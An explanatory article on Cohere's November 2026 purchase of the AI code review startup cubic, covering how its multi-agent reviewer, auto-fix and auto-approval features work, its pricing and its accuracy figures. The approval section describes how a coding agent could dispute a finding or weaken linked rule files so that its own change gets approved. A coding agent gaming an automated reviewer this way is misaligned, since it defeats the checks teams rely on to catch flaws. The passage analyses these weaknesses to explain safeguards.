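# Cohere's 2026 acquisition of the AI code review startup cubic

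## The purchase of cubic and the background to it

On 13 November 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses and governments, announced that it had bought cubic, a London startup with a handful of staff. Cubic's AI code review product uses language models to read programmers' proposed changes to software and report problems before the changes take effect. On the same day Cohere completed its purchase of AISLE, a security company of about 50 people with an office in Prague. Cohere gave no financial terms for either deal.

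Cohere announced in October that it intended to buy AISLE, but it gave no such notice for cubic. In *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, Scott (2026) took Cohere's post of 13 November to be the first sign of a purchase, and by then the deal had closed. Much of what an outsider can work out about the sale comes from reading Cohere's brief remarks alongside what cubic's founders had published about their company over the previous year and a half.

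### How code review works

A software team keeps its code in a shared store called the repository, and the version that runs the live product is the main branch. To add something, developers copy the main branch, edit the copy and merge their edits back into the original, as SiliconANGLE's *Cursor acquires AI code review startup Graphite* (2025) describes. Before merging, they open a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes, and colleagues examine it. The colleagues mostly read the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and deletes.

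Suppose that an online shop lets customers open their old invoices, and that a developer wants to keep a record of each visit to an invoice. The diff might look like this, with a minus sign before the deleted line and a plus sign before the new ones:

```
 def show_invoice(user, invoice_id):
-    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id, owner=user)
+    record_visit(invoice_id)
+    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
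     return page_for(invoice)
```

The new recording line works, but while rewriting the lookup, the developer or the developer's AI assistant removed the words that limited the search to the customer's own invoices. This created a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. A customer who changes the invoice number in the web address can now see someone else's name, address and purchases. A quick test would not reveal the flaw, because customers still see their own invoices as before.

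A review tool that spots the missing words leaves a comment on the line, and each problem a tool reports this way is a finding. Suppose the tool also warns, in a second comment, that the program will crash when no invoice has the requested number. If `find_invoice`, which is defined in a different file, already handles missing invoices by showing an error page, the second comment is a false positive, meaning a finding that is wrong or not worth acting on. The diff doesn't show how `find_invoice` handles missing invoices, so the reviewer, human or machine, has to read the other file.

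Dismissing a false positive takes about a minute, but developers who have read ten useless comments also tend to skim the eleventh, and may miss an important one, such as the comment about the invoices.

### Why review became the slow step

AI assistants made code much faster to write, but reviewing it still takes about as long as before. In a hypothetical team, a change takes one engineer four hours to write and another engineer one hour to review, for a total of five hours. If an AI assistant cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls to two hours, half of which is review. The team then works two and a half times as fast, although writing is four times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the team could work at most five times as fast as it originally did, because each change would still need an hour of review.

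Reviews may also take longer when code comes from an AI assistant. An engineer who wrote a change by hand can explain every line, but one who accepted it from an assistant may never have read it closely, leaving the reviewer to be the first to do so. cubic's founders, Allis Yao and Paul Sanglé-Ferrière, encountered this problem at their previous startup. In *Launch HN*, their post introducing cubic on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Allis and Paul (2025) recalled that they had more pull requests to review, missed subtle AI-written bugs, and found themselves "rubber-stamping" changes they did not deeply understand. In *cubic ships code 60x faster with Claude*, a customer story published by Anthropic, whose Claude models cubic used, Yao said that teams once worried about how fast they could write a feature and now worry about whether the code is sound and does what they intended.

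Both founders and Anthropic had a commercial interest, since the founders were selling a review tool and Anthropic was selling them a model. Prasad (2026), in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*, has less of a commercial interest because he works on the to-do list app Todoist. He writes that by August 2025 the number of pull requests there was growing by double-digit percentages every month and reviews were delaying the engineers. Figures on the amount of new software fit these accounts. Dominguez (2026), in *A YC Startup Just Beat Claude Code, Cursor, and Gemini*, reproduces a Financial Times chart in which the number of new iPhone apps was rising by more than 40 per cent a year. The amount of code that British and American developers sent to GitHub, the main site for hosting code, was also rising steeply in the chart.

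Todoist then built its own reviewer, which handles about 4,500 reviews a month at an average cost below two dollars each. If a to-do list company could build one, AI reviewers were no longer scarce by the time Cohere was looking to buy. Model makers were entering the market too. Within two weeks of Cohere's announcement, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) attributes the launch to the same imbalance between how fast code is written and how slowly it is reviewed. Since a buyer in November 2026 could get some kind of reviewer elsewhere, it was paying for cubic's team and for how well cubic's reviewer worked.

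### Cohere and sovereign AI

Cohere launched in Toronto in 2019, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Aidan Gomez is its chief executive. It had more than 800 staff when it bought cubic. It makes the Command family of language models, along with models for search, speech recognition, translation and document reading. It also sells North, a workplace platform for AI agents, search and automation. Cohere sells to organisations and seeks business from banks, public bodies, telephone companies, hospitals and manufacturers. In an announcement by its partner Mila, a Quebec AI research institute, Cohere describes itself as "security-first" and stresses that customers can choose where its software runs.

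That choice is the core of what Cohere calls sovereign AI, which is AI that a government or company runs under its own control of data, infrastructure and operations. A hospital whose doctors paste patient notes into an ordinary chatbot has none of this control, because the notes go to someone else's computers and the supplier can alter or withdraw the model at any time. If the hospital ran a model on its own machines, or on machines that a cloud company reserved for it, the notes would stay on those machines and the model would change only when the hospital changed it. In announcing the two purchases, Cohere argued that organisations should not have to give up such control to get advanced AI.

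Journalists and politicians often use the phrase in a national sense. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, applies it to efforts by countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea to build alternatives to American and Chinese technology. The phrase can apply in one sense but not the other. A French ministry that runs an American model on its own servers controls its data and operations but still depends on American work for the model. A French firm that sends its documents over the internet to a French chatbot uses a French model but lacks that control.

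Cohere benefits from the overlap between the two senses of sovereignty. It can offer a bank in Frankfurt control over the software and offer the German government a supplier from outside the United States and China. The Canadian government has taken an interest in the company for similar reasons. *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025) presented a memorandum of understanding with Cohere as a way to explore sovereign AI in public services and protect the country's "digital sovereignty". Below, "sovereignty" has Cohere's meaning, control by the organisation that uses the AI, unless the national sense is explicit.

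The strictest form of control is an air-gapped system, cut off from the internet and all other outside networks. Military and intelligence bodies use such systems, as do some operators of power stations and other plants. Staff bring in new software on physical media after checking it. An AI model there has to run entirely on the machines inside, so products that depend on sending data to their makers' servers will not work. Cohere says organisations increasingly need AI to run in air-gapped environments, as well as in private clouds and on their own premises. At its launch, cubic was a cloud service that could run in none of these, and its founders conceded that it would not suit teams whose security rules require software on their own machines.

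### From mrge to cubic

The company began in early 2025 under the name mrge. Tiny Startups, a directory of young companies, featured it on 30 March as a platform that helped developers merge pull requests 40 per cent faster (*mrge.io*, 2025). It launched on Hacker News on 15 April with the slogan "Cursor for code review", a reference to the popular AI code editor. By then the founders had joined the spring 2025 batch of Y Combinator, a Californian accelerator that invests small sums in startups and coaches their founders. They already had a few well-known users: Cal.com, which makes scheduling software; n8n, which makes a tool for automating office tasks; and Better Auth, an open-source project that handles logins.

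Hacker News readers gave the product a mixed reception. One tried it on a pull request of about 500 lines and got 11 findings. Only one was relevant, and a conventional checking program had also caught it. The tool missed the bug that broke the software, as had the human reviewers. The reader admitted that this was a sample of one. A contributor to Cartography, another open-source project, had been using the tool for some time and was very happy with it, especially because it picked up the project's own conventions and checked new code against them. Yao replied to the first reader that large open-source projects had seen some false positives but still found the reviews worth having. These comments were about a product a few weeks old, so they are weak evidence about the one Cohere bought 19 months later.

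Allis and Paul offered the service for free at first. They planned to charge companies with private code per user and keep it free for open-source projects. In their note on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, the founders introduce "cubic (formerly mrge)" and offer a two-week free trial. Readers still call it mrge in the comments, so the name probably changed soon after the note was first posted.

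Yao and Sanglé-Ferrière founded cubic, and Sanglé-Ferrière was its chief executive. Both signed the two launch notes as founders, he called her his co-founder on Hacker News, and Anthropic also names both as founders. However, Y Combinator's *Jobs at cubic*, as it stood in April 2026, shows only Sanglé-Ferrière, as "Founder & CEO". He introduced the second version of the product, cubic 2.0, as "the founder of cubic" in a note that hunted.space preserves. The list of makers on Product Hunt's *cubic* credits him alone with that version, though it still gives Yao the title of founder. The published material does not establish whether Yao was still at the company when Cohere bought it. No source reports that she left, and she may simply not have worked on that launch.

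Their careers explain some of the product's emphasis on large teams and security. Yao had led engineering teams at Instagram and its parent company Meta. Sanglé-Ferrière, who grew up in London, had worked as a machine learning engineer and product manager, including at the review site Yelp and the British email security company Tessian. Anthropic's phrase "former Instagram and Meta engineers" therefore applies only to Yao.

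Work at Startup's job advertisement *Founding Design Engineer @cubic (YC X25) at cubic (X25)* lists Vercel Ventures, the investment arm of a web hosting company, and Peak XV, formerly Sequoia India, among cubic's early investors. Several individuals also invested, including Zeno Rocha, the founder of the email service Resend. The advertisement also lists the Linux Foundation as a user and gives the company's aim as an "AI-native replacement to Github", which is much broader than a tool that comments on pull requests.

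There is little evidence of how large the business became. Dominguez, who writes a newsletter on AI companies, reported in April 2026 that cubic had gone from nothing to one million dollars of annual recurring revenue in under a year. This is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at a given moment, which differs from the revenue actually received over a year. He gave no source for the figure, and his article is admiring. He also reported that cubic was reviewing more than 250,000 repositories. That works out to about four dollars a year per repository, so the great majority probably belonged to people who paid nothing, as would be expected given that the founders meant to keep the service free for open-source work. Dominguez names n8n, Resend, the note-taking app Granola and the legal AI company Legora as customers. Resend is a weaker endorsement than the others because its founder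 had invested in cubic.

cubic's staff was tiny throughout. In April 2026, Y Combinator listed a London team of three with a vacancy for a first product engineer. In an undated advertisement, *Founding Product Engineer at cubic*, the recruiter Jack & Jill described a team of four, all former founders, and growth of 50 per cent a month, but did not specify what was growing. Nobody has published a headcount for November. Even if the team had doubled since the spring, it would have added less than one per cent to Cohere's workforce.

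### What Cohere bought

In the post announcing that it was "welcoming the team" of cubic, Cohere counts the startup among its four mergers and acquisitions of 2026 and calls it one of the leading platforms of its kind. Scott also reports that Cohere acquired the company. For AISLE, by contrast, Cohere announced the completion of an acquisition. Large technology companies often write of welcoming a team when they mainly want a startup's people and plan to wind down its product. Cohere's wording therefore leaves it unclear how much of cubic's value to Cohere lay in the software and how much in the handful of people who wrote it.

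Scott has disclosed two uses for those people. They are to set up a "secure coding vertical" inside Cohere and help Cohere's own engineers find vulnerabilities, improve their code and develop software faster. The second use alone could justify a small purchase, because Cohere's programs run inside banks and ministries. If a flaw like the one in the invoice example got into North, it would affect the network of every customer that runs North.

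The first use is harder to interpret, because "vertical" in business usually means a line of products or services for one field, whereas a group that serves only its colleagues would more naturally be called a team or a department. In its post, Cohere also promises new capabilities for "secure software development" as part of the platform it sells. The word and the promise both hint at an eventual offering for customers, but neither specifies a product, a date or a price.

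Cohere has not disclosed what it paid, and a single unsourced revenue figure from seven months before the sale is not a sound basis for estimating the price. Cohere gave AISLE's three co-founders named senior posts, but Scott's account includes no post for either founder of cubic and no number of staff making the move. It also leaves unclear whether cubic will keep selling reviews under its own name, whether n8n and the other paying customers will keep their service, and whether open-source projects will keep theirs for free. As of early December 2026, cubic does not appear to have made a public statement about the sale.

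One of these open questions is which model cubic's reviewer will use. The founders built it on Anthropic's Claude, and Scott names Anthropic among the American giants that Cohere wants to be the alternative to. Cohere can keep paying a competitor for the model, or it can move the reviewer to its own Command models and find out whether the findings are still as good.

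## How cubic reviews, fixes and approves code

cubic works as an app that a team installs on GitHub. Besides commenting on pull requests, it can write corrections, approve changes on the team's behalf and search code that the team merged years ago. The company rebuilt much of the product between its launch and the sale, and it revised its prices and limits several times. Accounts from 2025 therefore explain why the product looks as it does, but they are a poor guide to what Cohere got.

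### From notification to comment

When the developer at the hypothetical online shop opens the pull request with the invoice change, GitHub sends cubic a webhook, an automatic notification. cubic then starts a new container, an isolated workspace for the job. AI models process the diff and the surrounding code they need, and cubic posts their comments on the pull request. These steps come from the October 2026 edition of the company's manual, which opens with cubic's *AI review usage and limits*.

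The quality of the review depends on whether the reviewer reads the surrounding code. In the invoice example, it can't tell that the leak is real and the crash isn't until it opens the file that defines `find_invoice`.

Some code never reaches the models. By default, cubic skips draft pull requests, and it leaves out generated files and anything on the team's ignore list. It does not review more than 50,000 changed lines at once. If a pull request has more than 200 eligible files, cubic reviews only the 200 with the highest priority, leaving out less informative files such as tests. If a review of a very large change reports no problems, it may therefore have covered only part of the change.

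A team can also set the reviewer's sensitivity to low, medium or high, and cubic discards weak findings before posting the rest. Each comment has a priority from P0, for problems such as security holes and lost data, to P3, for style. The invoice leak should be a P0. Below the comment, cubic includes a prompt that the developer can paste into a coding assistant, worded to make the assistant check whether the problem is real before changing anything.

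Developers can also run a review on their own computers before they open a pull request. cubic made this version faster and less thorough on purpose, and recommends it only as an early check.

### The 2025 redesign

cubic's first reviewer put the diff and some information about the codebase into one large prompt and published the list of comments that came back. Sanglé-Ferrière, in *Learnings from building AI agents*, recalls that it mistook matters of style for critical bugs and complained about problems that the author had already fixed. It also repeated the warnings of linters, which are conventional programs that check code against fixed rules. Longer prompts barely helped, and neither did changing the settings that control how varied a model's output is. The team then added exceptions to the prompt one by one, telling the model to ignore unused variables in test files, for instance,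 or to leave text documents alone. As the list grew, the model overlooked many of them.

The team replaced the single prompt with several agents, each a model with its own instructions that can take multiple steps and use tools. A planner looks over the change and chooses which checks to run. A security agent looks for flaws such as weak authentication, a duplication agent looks for copied code, and an editorial agent looks for typos and documentation that no longer matches the code. *How cubic reduced false positives by 51% by orchestrating their multi-agent system*, a customer story from Inngest, whose software coordinated the agents, also describes a filtering agent that tried to confirm the others' findings and remove false positives. The agents can work in parallel, so adding one doesn't necessarily slow the review.

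Narrow instructions should reduce noise because each agent has fewer of them to overlook. A security agent doesn't need the exceptions about text documents, and because its only task is security, it is less likely to comment on variable names. However, relying on a planner adds a risk that a single prompt avoids. If the planner mistakes the invoice change for simple record-keeping and doesn't call the security agent, no agent checks for the leak.

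The agents also have to read much of the same material. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their makers usually charge by the token. If the code and instructions for a review came to 20,000 tokens, a model given a single prompt would read 20,000 tokens, while a planner, three specialists and a filter that each read everything would read 100,000 in total. Sanglé-Ferrière acknowledges that overlapping context raised cubic's token use and writes that caching kept it under control. With caching, the model's maker usually stores the results of processing a passage that several prompts share and charges less for reading it again, but this doesn't reduce the cost of what each agent writes.

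The redesign also required agents to write their reasoning before each finding. In Sanglé-Ferrière's example, the agent first notes that a value called `cfg` can be empty on line 42 and that line 47 uses it without a check, then reports a possible crash with a confidence of 0.81. The order matters because a language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An explanation written after a finding only has to fit that finding, whereas an agent that reasons first and can't point to a line where `cfg` becomes empty has little basis for a finding. The written reasoning also helped cubic's engineers trace bad comments to their causes, but it uses extra tokens for every finding, including those that the filter discards.

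An agent's reasoning can sound convincing and still be wrong. For example, an agent could report that the invoice search may return nothing and that the next line uses the result, when the file with the error page shows that this is not a bug. Agents therefore need tools to look things up. The early agent had a language server (the program that lets a code editor jump from the use of a function to its definition), static analysis (software that examines code for known kinds of error without running it), test runners and other tools. The team found from the reasoning logs that most reviews relied on a few tools and that the others caused confusion, so it kept only a simplified language server and a basic terminal.

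The language server and the terminal are enough for the invoice change. The language server finds where `find_invoice` is defined, and the terminal can search for other code that calls it. A shorter list of tools also uses fewer tokens, because a model has to read each tool's description and its output. The drawback is losing the evidence from static analysis and tests, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement. cubic later used both in other parts of the product. Its codebase scans used static analysis, and the agent that writes fixes used tests.

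Inngest also describes a switch from giving the agents a lot of context in advance to letting them fetch it when they need it. A simple code change then uses few tokens, while a complicated one may take many rounds of fetching. The agent also has to recognise that it is missing something, because having the right tools doesn't help if it never opens the file that defines `find_invoice`.

Sanglé-Ferrière credits the redesign with a 51 per cent fall in false positives. Because cubic later replaced the review engine again, it is unclear how much of the redesign was still in use when Cohere bought the company.

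### What the reviewer learns about a team

Sanglé-Ferrière (2026) announced the new engine in *cubic 2.0* on 12 January. He did not list its agents, and cubic's October manual says only that different models handle different review tasks. Most of the changes he described concern what the reviewer reads before it comments. A reviewer unfamiliar with a project can mistake code that follows its conventions for an error, or miss code that breaks something specific to it. cubic therefore began reading the guides that developers keep in their repositories, such as the introductory README file and the rules for contributors.

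cubic also began to look up the documentation for the version of each library (a package of ready-made code) that a project uses. A library's functions can change between versions, so a model trained on the old version might flag a correct use of the new one or miss an outdated use. cubic uses all this material both to produce findings and to filter out bad ones. It also started to keep a copy of the codebase for a short time, so that a developer who pushes two updates in quick succession doesn't have to wait for a second download.

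By October 2026, cubic also read the instruction files that teams write for AI coding assistants, and the settings file of CodeRabbit, a rival reviewer. It could follow a link from the pull request to a ticket in a project tracker such as Jira or Linear, compare the code with the ticket's requirements, and post a table of what was done and what was missing. This can catch code that works but isn't what was asked for, which a reviewer couldn't detect from the code alone.

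Much of what a team expects from its code isn't written in any file, but experienced engineers enforce it in their review comments. cubic therefore lets a team name up to five senior reviewers and extracts rules from their old reviews. cubic extended this search from the past year to the past four, and a team can choose people who have since left. The reviewer also learns from replies to its own comments. A general request such as "Require pagination for endpoints that return lists" can become a rule for later reviews, unlike a request to rename one variable. A rule can have exceptions, such as requiring a login for every address on a site except a public status page. Each week cubic merges duplicate rules and retires those that no longer improve its reviews.

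Because cubic learns from old comments, it can pick up a habit that a senior engineer insisted on for years but the team has since dropped. Team members can read, edit and delete the rules, but this helps only if someone checks for outdated ones.

A team that already knows what it wants can write a custom agent in plain English. cubic's example is an agent that flags code likely to make repeated database calls inside a loop. The online shop might write one that flags any invoice search without an owner. That agent would have pointed to the leak in the example, though a team usually thinks of such a rule after its first leak. A custom agent can cover the whole codebase or only certain folders, and its text can be up to 10,000 characters long. Most repositories can have five active at once, or 15 on plans that include codebase scans. Once at least five of an agent's findings have a known outcome,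 cubic marks the agent with a warning if developers fix fewer than half of its findings.

cubic lets a team link a repository to as many as five others, so its reviewer can catch errors that don't show up in one repository alone. For example, a shop might keep its website in one repository and the server that supplies its invoices in another. If a developer renames a field on the server from `total` to `amount`, the server's tests pass, but the website still looks up `total` and shows a blank. The team explains in up to 80 words what the linked repositories share. When a pull request changes the shared part, the reviewer opens the other repository and cites the file that needs a matching change. The explanation has to be specific, because the reviewer may skip the check or run it far too often if the explanation says only that the repositories are related.

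### Repeat reviews, Ultrareview and the bill

After each push of new code to a pull request, cubic runs an incremental review, which covers only what has changed since the last review and posts only new findings. If the new code fixes an earlier finding, cubic closes that discussion. Incremental reviews have gaps. For example, when a developer rewrites a branch's history and the rewrite includes a renamed file, cubic skips the review and won't automatically approve the pull request afterwards unless someone requests a full review.

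cubic offers Ultrareview for changes in which a missed bug would do serious damage. The review makes several passes using the company's most capable models. Its usual length is about nine minutes according to one page of the manual and about 30 according to another. Developers can request an Ultrareview in a comment, and a team can have it start automatically when a change touches certain files, such as those that alter a database's structure. A classifier can also pick out risky pull requests. In 2026, cubic narrowed the classifier's selection from more than a third of pull requests to the riskiest 15 per cent and cut its decision time from about five seconds to less than one.

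The classifier runs only when a developer opens a pull request or marks it as ready for review. If a developer opens a harmless pull request and adds a change to the payment system the next day, that change gets an ordinary incremental review unless somebody requests a more thorough one.

cubic charges for pull request reviews by the reviewed line. cubic counts both added and deleted lines, so a change with 1,000 added and 200 deleted lines uses 1,200. An Ultrareview counts three times as much, or 3,600 for the same change. If the author then pushes another 100 changed lines, the incremental review adds 100. Asking for a complete new review would count the whole change again.

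Each paid seat, meaning each developer with a licence, adds to an allowance that the team shares:

| Plan | Reviewed lines per seat in each billing period |
| - | - |
| Team | 40,000 |
| Pro | 80,000 |
| Max | 160,000 |

Five developers on the Pro plan share 400,000 lines, enough for 333 ordinary reviews of the example change or 111 Ultrareviews. The Max plan costs $200 per developer per month, or $1.25 per 1,000 lines if the team uses its full allowance, so an ordinary review of the example change costs $1.50 and an Ultrareview $4.50. Beyond the allowance, cubic sells blocks of 10,000 lines for $20, which brings the cost of those reviews to $2.40 and $7.20.

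The narrower selection for Ultrareview matters because of these prices. If risky pull requests are as long as others and a third of all pull requests get an Ultrareview instead of an ordinary review, the team uses about 67 per cent more lines than it would with ordinary reviews alone. If 15 per cent get one, it uses 30 per cent more.

Customers don't pay for the surrounding code that the models read. A developer who edits one line of a function that the whole program relies on uses two reviewed lines, one deleted and one added, even if the agents have to open 50 files to judge the effect. cubic pays for that reading, so it benefits from caching and from agents that fetch only what they need. The pricing also suits a market where AI writes much of the code. A coding agent that opens pull requests under its own name needs no paid seat, but its lines count towards the team's allowance, so the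 bill grows with the amount of code as well as the number of programmers. A team that turns on automatic purchases of extra lines has no spending limit unless it sets one.

Open-source projects can still use the service free of charge within fair-use limits, and private teams that don't pay get 20 reviews a month.

### Searching code that is already merged

Pull request reviews can do little about flaws already in the main branch, so cubic also offers codebase scans to find problems in merged code. Each scan copies the repository into an isolated environment and, according to cubic, runs thousands of agents in parallel alongside static analysis. The agents start with a map of the code and an automatically written guide to the product. They trace data across files, try to confirm each suspected problem, merge duplicates and score the remaining findings by severity and confidence. A scan takes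 two to six hours for a small repository and up to two days for a large one. Later scans focus on changes since the last successful scan.

A scan covers more than a review. Besides faulty logic, it looks for passwords left in the code, mistakes in server configuration files, and libraries with a CVE, an entry in the public register of known vulnerabilities. Conventional scanners often flag any project that includes an affected version of a library, but cubic reports the vulnerability only if the project calls the vulnerable part. This should remove many false positives if the agents correctly trace every route through the code. The company concedes that customers may still want other tools to test running programs and detect malware in libraries.

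In 2026 cubic added a way to check its findings against data from live software. Customers can connect PostHog, Sentry or Datadog, services that collect logs and error reports. The agents look in the code for messages that a suspected bug would produce, then search the logs for them. If they find a match, cubic shows how often the problem has occurred and links to the log entries. A team with 200 findings could start with those already affecting its users.

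This works best for bugs that produce errors, such as crashes. The invoice leak leaves almost no trace, because the program finds the invoice, records the visit and shows the page just as it would for the rightful owner. Many security flaws also leave little evidence in the logs before an attacker finds them. A lack of matching log entries is therefore weak evidence that a vulnerability is harmless, and a team that uses log evidence to decide what to fix first may leave the most serious problem until last.

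Scans were still in a test phase in October, and customers had to request them. The Pro and Max plans include scans of up to three repositories in any 90-day period, and these scans don't count toward the allowance of reviewed lines.

### Agents that write the fixes

Each finding has a button that sends a coding agent to fix it. Developers can also request a fix by tagging cubic in a comment. The agent works in an isolated environment, usually for one to three minutes, and adds its fix to the pull request's branch, never directly to the main branch. Each request in a comment needs a new tag, because people also discuss code there. If an engineer replies "can we change this to a list?" without tagging cubic, the software leaves the code alone. Teams can also pass the work to a coding agent from Cursor.

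A newer feature, auto-fix, works through all the findings on a pull request without a separate request for each. The agent reads the code to check whether a finding is real, changes the code if it is, and runs the project's linters and tests where it can. It then posts a verdict, with a link to the new code if the finding was real or an explanation if it was false. If a fix would undo part of what the author intended, the agent posts a question and leaves the finding open. In the invoice example, the agent could restore `owner=user` and keep the line that records visits, since the two don't conflict.

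Each fix triggers another review, which may produce more findings and fixes, until a review finds no problems. cubic's agent handles at most 100 different findings per pull request in a billing period, and it stops after three failed runs in a row. The Team plan covers two pull requests per seat in each period, the Pro plan 10 and the Max plan 20. Auto-fix was still in testing in October, and by default someone has to turn it on for each pull request.

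The cycle has no independent reviewer. cubic's reviewer raises a finding, its fixing agent decides whether the finding is real, and the reviewer then examines the result. A clean final review shows that the two agents agree. It is better evidence that the code works when the project has good tests, because test results don't depend on either agent's output.

### When cubic approves a change

Many teams require an approval before anyone can merge a pull request. cubic can give that approval, though the feature is off by default. In "shadow" mode, cubic only reports what it would have approved, and in "live" mode it submits a real approval to GitHub. cubic recommends starting in shadow mode and going live once the decisions match the team's expectations. A team can limit approvals to changes that an approval agent rates as low-risk, write its own conditions in plain English, or let cubic approve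 every change that passes review.

By default, any open finding blocks approval, whatever its priority. Teams can relax this rule. With the loosest settings, cubic will approve a pull request even after posting a P0 finding on it.

Some findings are false, so blocking on every finding can hold up a pull request needlessly. Until 2026, cubic ignored replies disputing a finding unless they came from a person with a cubic account, and the pull request stayed blocked. Now cubic drops a finding if the coding agent, the author or anyone with permission to change the repository replies that it is wrong. Once no blocking findings remain, cubic checks again whether it can approve the change, without waiting for new code. A coding agent's reply doesn't become a rule for later reviews, because only members of the repository can teach the reviewer.

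Under the low-risk and custom policies, the approval agent then sees the finding and the reply, and checks the reply against the diff. The agent can ask for a human review if the problem still seems real. The policy that accepts every clean change has no such check, and closing the last discussion is enough for approval.

Suppose that a coding agent wrote the invoice change, cubic reported the missing words, and the coding agent replied that another part of the program already checks who owns each invoice. That may be true, but the diff doesn't show it, because that check would be in a different file. cubic says an approval agent with custom conditions receives a description of the pull request, the diff, its earlier decision and the findings with their replies. It doesn't list the rest of the codebase. The approval agent can still refuse, and a change to who may see invoices should not count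 as low-risk anyway. But the agent has the least information when a dispute depends on code that the pull request didn't change, which is the kind of dispute that led the reviewer to read other files.

Other safeguards don't depend on a model's judgement. A team can name files that cubic must never approve, such as those for payments and logins, or limit approval to a folder of documentation. cubic reads its settings file only from the main branch, so a coding agent's pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval. The instruction files that a team links to a custom agent are less secure, because cubic reads the pull request's version of them. If a change weakened the shop's written rule about invoice searches, cubic would review that change under the weakened rule, unless the team had listed the file as one that needs human approval.

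GitHub's own rules still apply. If the shop requires a named person to approve any change to its invoice code, cubic's approval can't replace theirs. If it requires one approval from any reviewer, cubic's may be the only one. GitHub can also require tests to pass, which stops many bad changes, but the agent that wrote the code may have written the tests too. cubic's own review page hides test files by default so that reviewers see the non-test code first. The top of the page shows how many test files there are, and reviewers can choose to see them.

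The rules about disputes apply only after someone has found a problem. If the model that wrote the invoice change and the models that review it all miss the missing words, there is no finding to block approval and no reply to check. Lists of protected files and required human reviewers still help, because they don't depend on a finding. Teams can see how much they rely on human reviewers from cubic's statistics, which show the share of merged pull requests that a person other than the author reviewed, excluding cubic's own reviews.

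## How well cubic works

cubic published two sets of figures on its own accuracy, one after the redesign of 2025 and one for cubic 2.0. Both suggest that developers had fewer useless comments to read, but neither shows how many bugs the reviewer missed. Code Review Bench, an outside test, tries to measure both. cubic came seventh, first and third in rankings published between March and July 2026, but these rankings came from different parts of the test, so the product didn't necessarily change as much as its position did.

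### cubic's own figures

In 2025, Sanglé-Ferrière reported that false positives had fallen by 51 per cent and that the median number of comments per pull request had halved. The figures covered six weeks and hundreds of pull requests from open-source and private projects. He didn't say how many comments there were or who decided which were false positives.

Readers on Hacker News objected that a reviewer that posts half as many comments may also catch fewer real problems. Precision is the share of a tool's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems it finds. Comments on customers' code can give a rough idea of precision but not of recall, because they don't include the bugs the tool missed.

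Suppose the old reviewer posted ten comments on a typical pull request, six of them false. A literal 51 per cent cut in false positives would leave three. If cubic posted five comments in all, only two would be correct, down from four, and recall would have halved. But Sanglé-Ferrière may have meant that the *share* of false comments fell by 51 per cent, from 60 to 29 per cent. Three or four of the five comments would then be correct, and the loss of recall would be small. The real totals could differ from either version, because a median gives little information about the longest reviews.

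cubic's answer was that recall did not fall. Sanglé-Ferrière mentions extensive offline testing, which could have measured recall if the test changes contained known bugs, but he published neither the tests nor a recall figure.

Hacker News readers also doubted the confidence score that cubic's agents attach to each finding, such as the 0.81 in Sanglé-Ferrière's example. A language model generates that number the same way it generates any other text, so the finding may not have an 81 per cent chance of being correct. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is correct. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 4, which cubic was using at the time, is typically correct about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence, but offers no data for this. To check, cubic could count how many of a few hundred findings with scores near 0.8 were correct. Poorly calibrated scores can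 still be useful if correct findings tend to score higher than false ones, because cubic can then find a good cut-off by trial and error.

For cubic 2.0, Sanglé-Ferrière compared January 2026 with three months earlier. The share of cubic's comments that developers addressed in later commits (the batches of edits they add to a pull request) had risen from 20 to 60 per cent. That is a large improvement for anyone who has to read the comments, but a reviewer could achieve it without finding more bugs. For example, the share would rise by the same amount if the reviewer cut its comments from 30 to ten and developers addressed six in both cases.

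He also reported that the "upvote ratio" had risen from 1.05 to 1.47. If this means upvotes per downvote, about 60 per cent of votes were favourable, up from 51 per cent. Anthropic, however, reports in a customer story that 98 per cent of cubic's comments receive positive feedback. That would mean 49 upvotes for every downvote, so the two companies must have counted different things. Anthropic also credits cubic with cutting the wait for a first review from two hours to two minutes, and with helping teams ship code 28 per cent faster after two weeks. A faster review is not necessarily a careful one, and Anthropic does not explain how the 28 per cent was measured.

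Sanglé-Ferrière's comparisons with rivals have a better design, because they use only repositories where both tools were running. They count the issues that one tool found, the other missed, and developers later addressed. Cubic found 50 per cent more of these than CodeRabbit, and twice as many as Cursor's reviewer. He added that developers did not address 80 per cent of the comments that CodeRabbit made and cubic didn't. He gave no matching figure for the comments that only cubic made, and didn't say how many repositories he used. The teams had also all chosen to install cubic, some perhaps because they were unhappy with the tool they already had.

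### Code Review Bench

Rival companies have also tested these tools. DeepSource, which sells code review software itself, sums up the results in the title *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. In February 2026, Martian, an AI research company that doesn't sell a code reviewer, released *Code Review Bench* as an open alternative. The benchmark has two parts, which define precision and recall differently.

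The offline part uses 50 pull requests from five open-source projects, including the scheduling software Cal.com and the error tracker Sentry. Each pull request comes with a list of human-verified problems that a reviewer should catch. Testers copy the pull requests into a GitHub organisation where the tool is running and let it review them. A language model splits each review into separate findings, and a judge model checks whether each finding describes the same underlying problem as an item on the list. Precision is the share of the tool's findings that match the list, and recall is the share of the list that the tool finds.

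The pull requests are old and public, so a model may have been trained on them and their fixes. The online part avoids this by continually collecting new pull requests that review tools have commented on. A language model extracts the tool's suggestions, identifies what the developers fixed in later commits, and matches the two. Here precision is the share of suggestions that match a later fix, and recall is the share of later fixes that the tool had suggested.

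Both parts combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Graphite, a reviewer that Cursor's maker bought, is an extreme case. *Stop “Vibe Merging”*, by the newsletter writer shmulc, reports that Graphite had a precision of 75.0 per cent but a recall of only 8.8 per cent in the offline part. The ordinary average of the two is about 42 per cent, but Graphite's F1 score is 15.7 per cent, a fairer mark for a tool that misses about ten problems out of eleven.

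### Seventh, first and third

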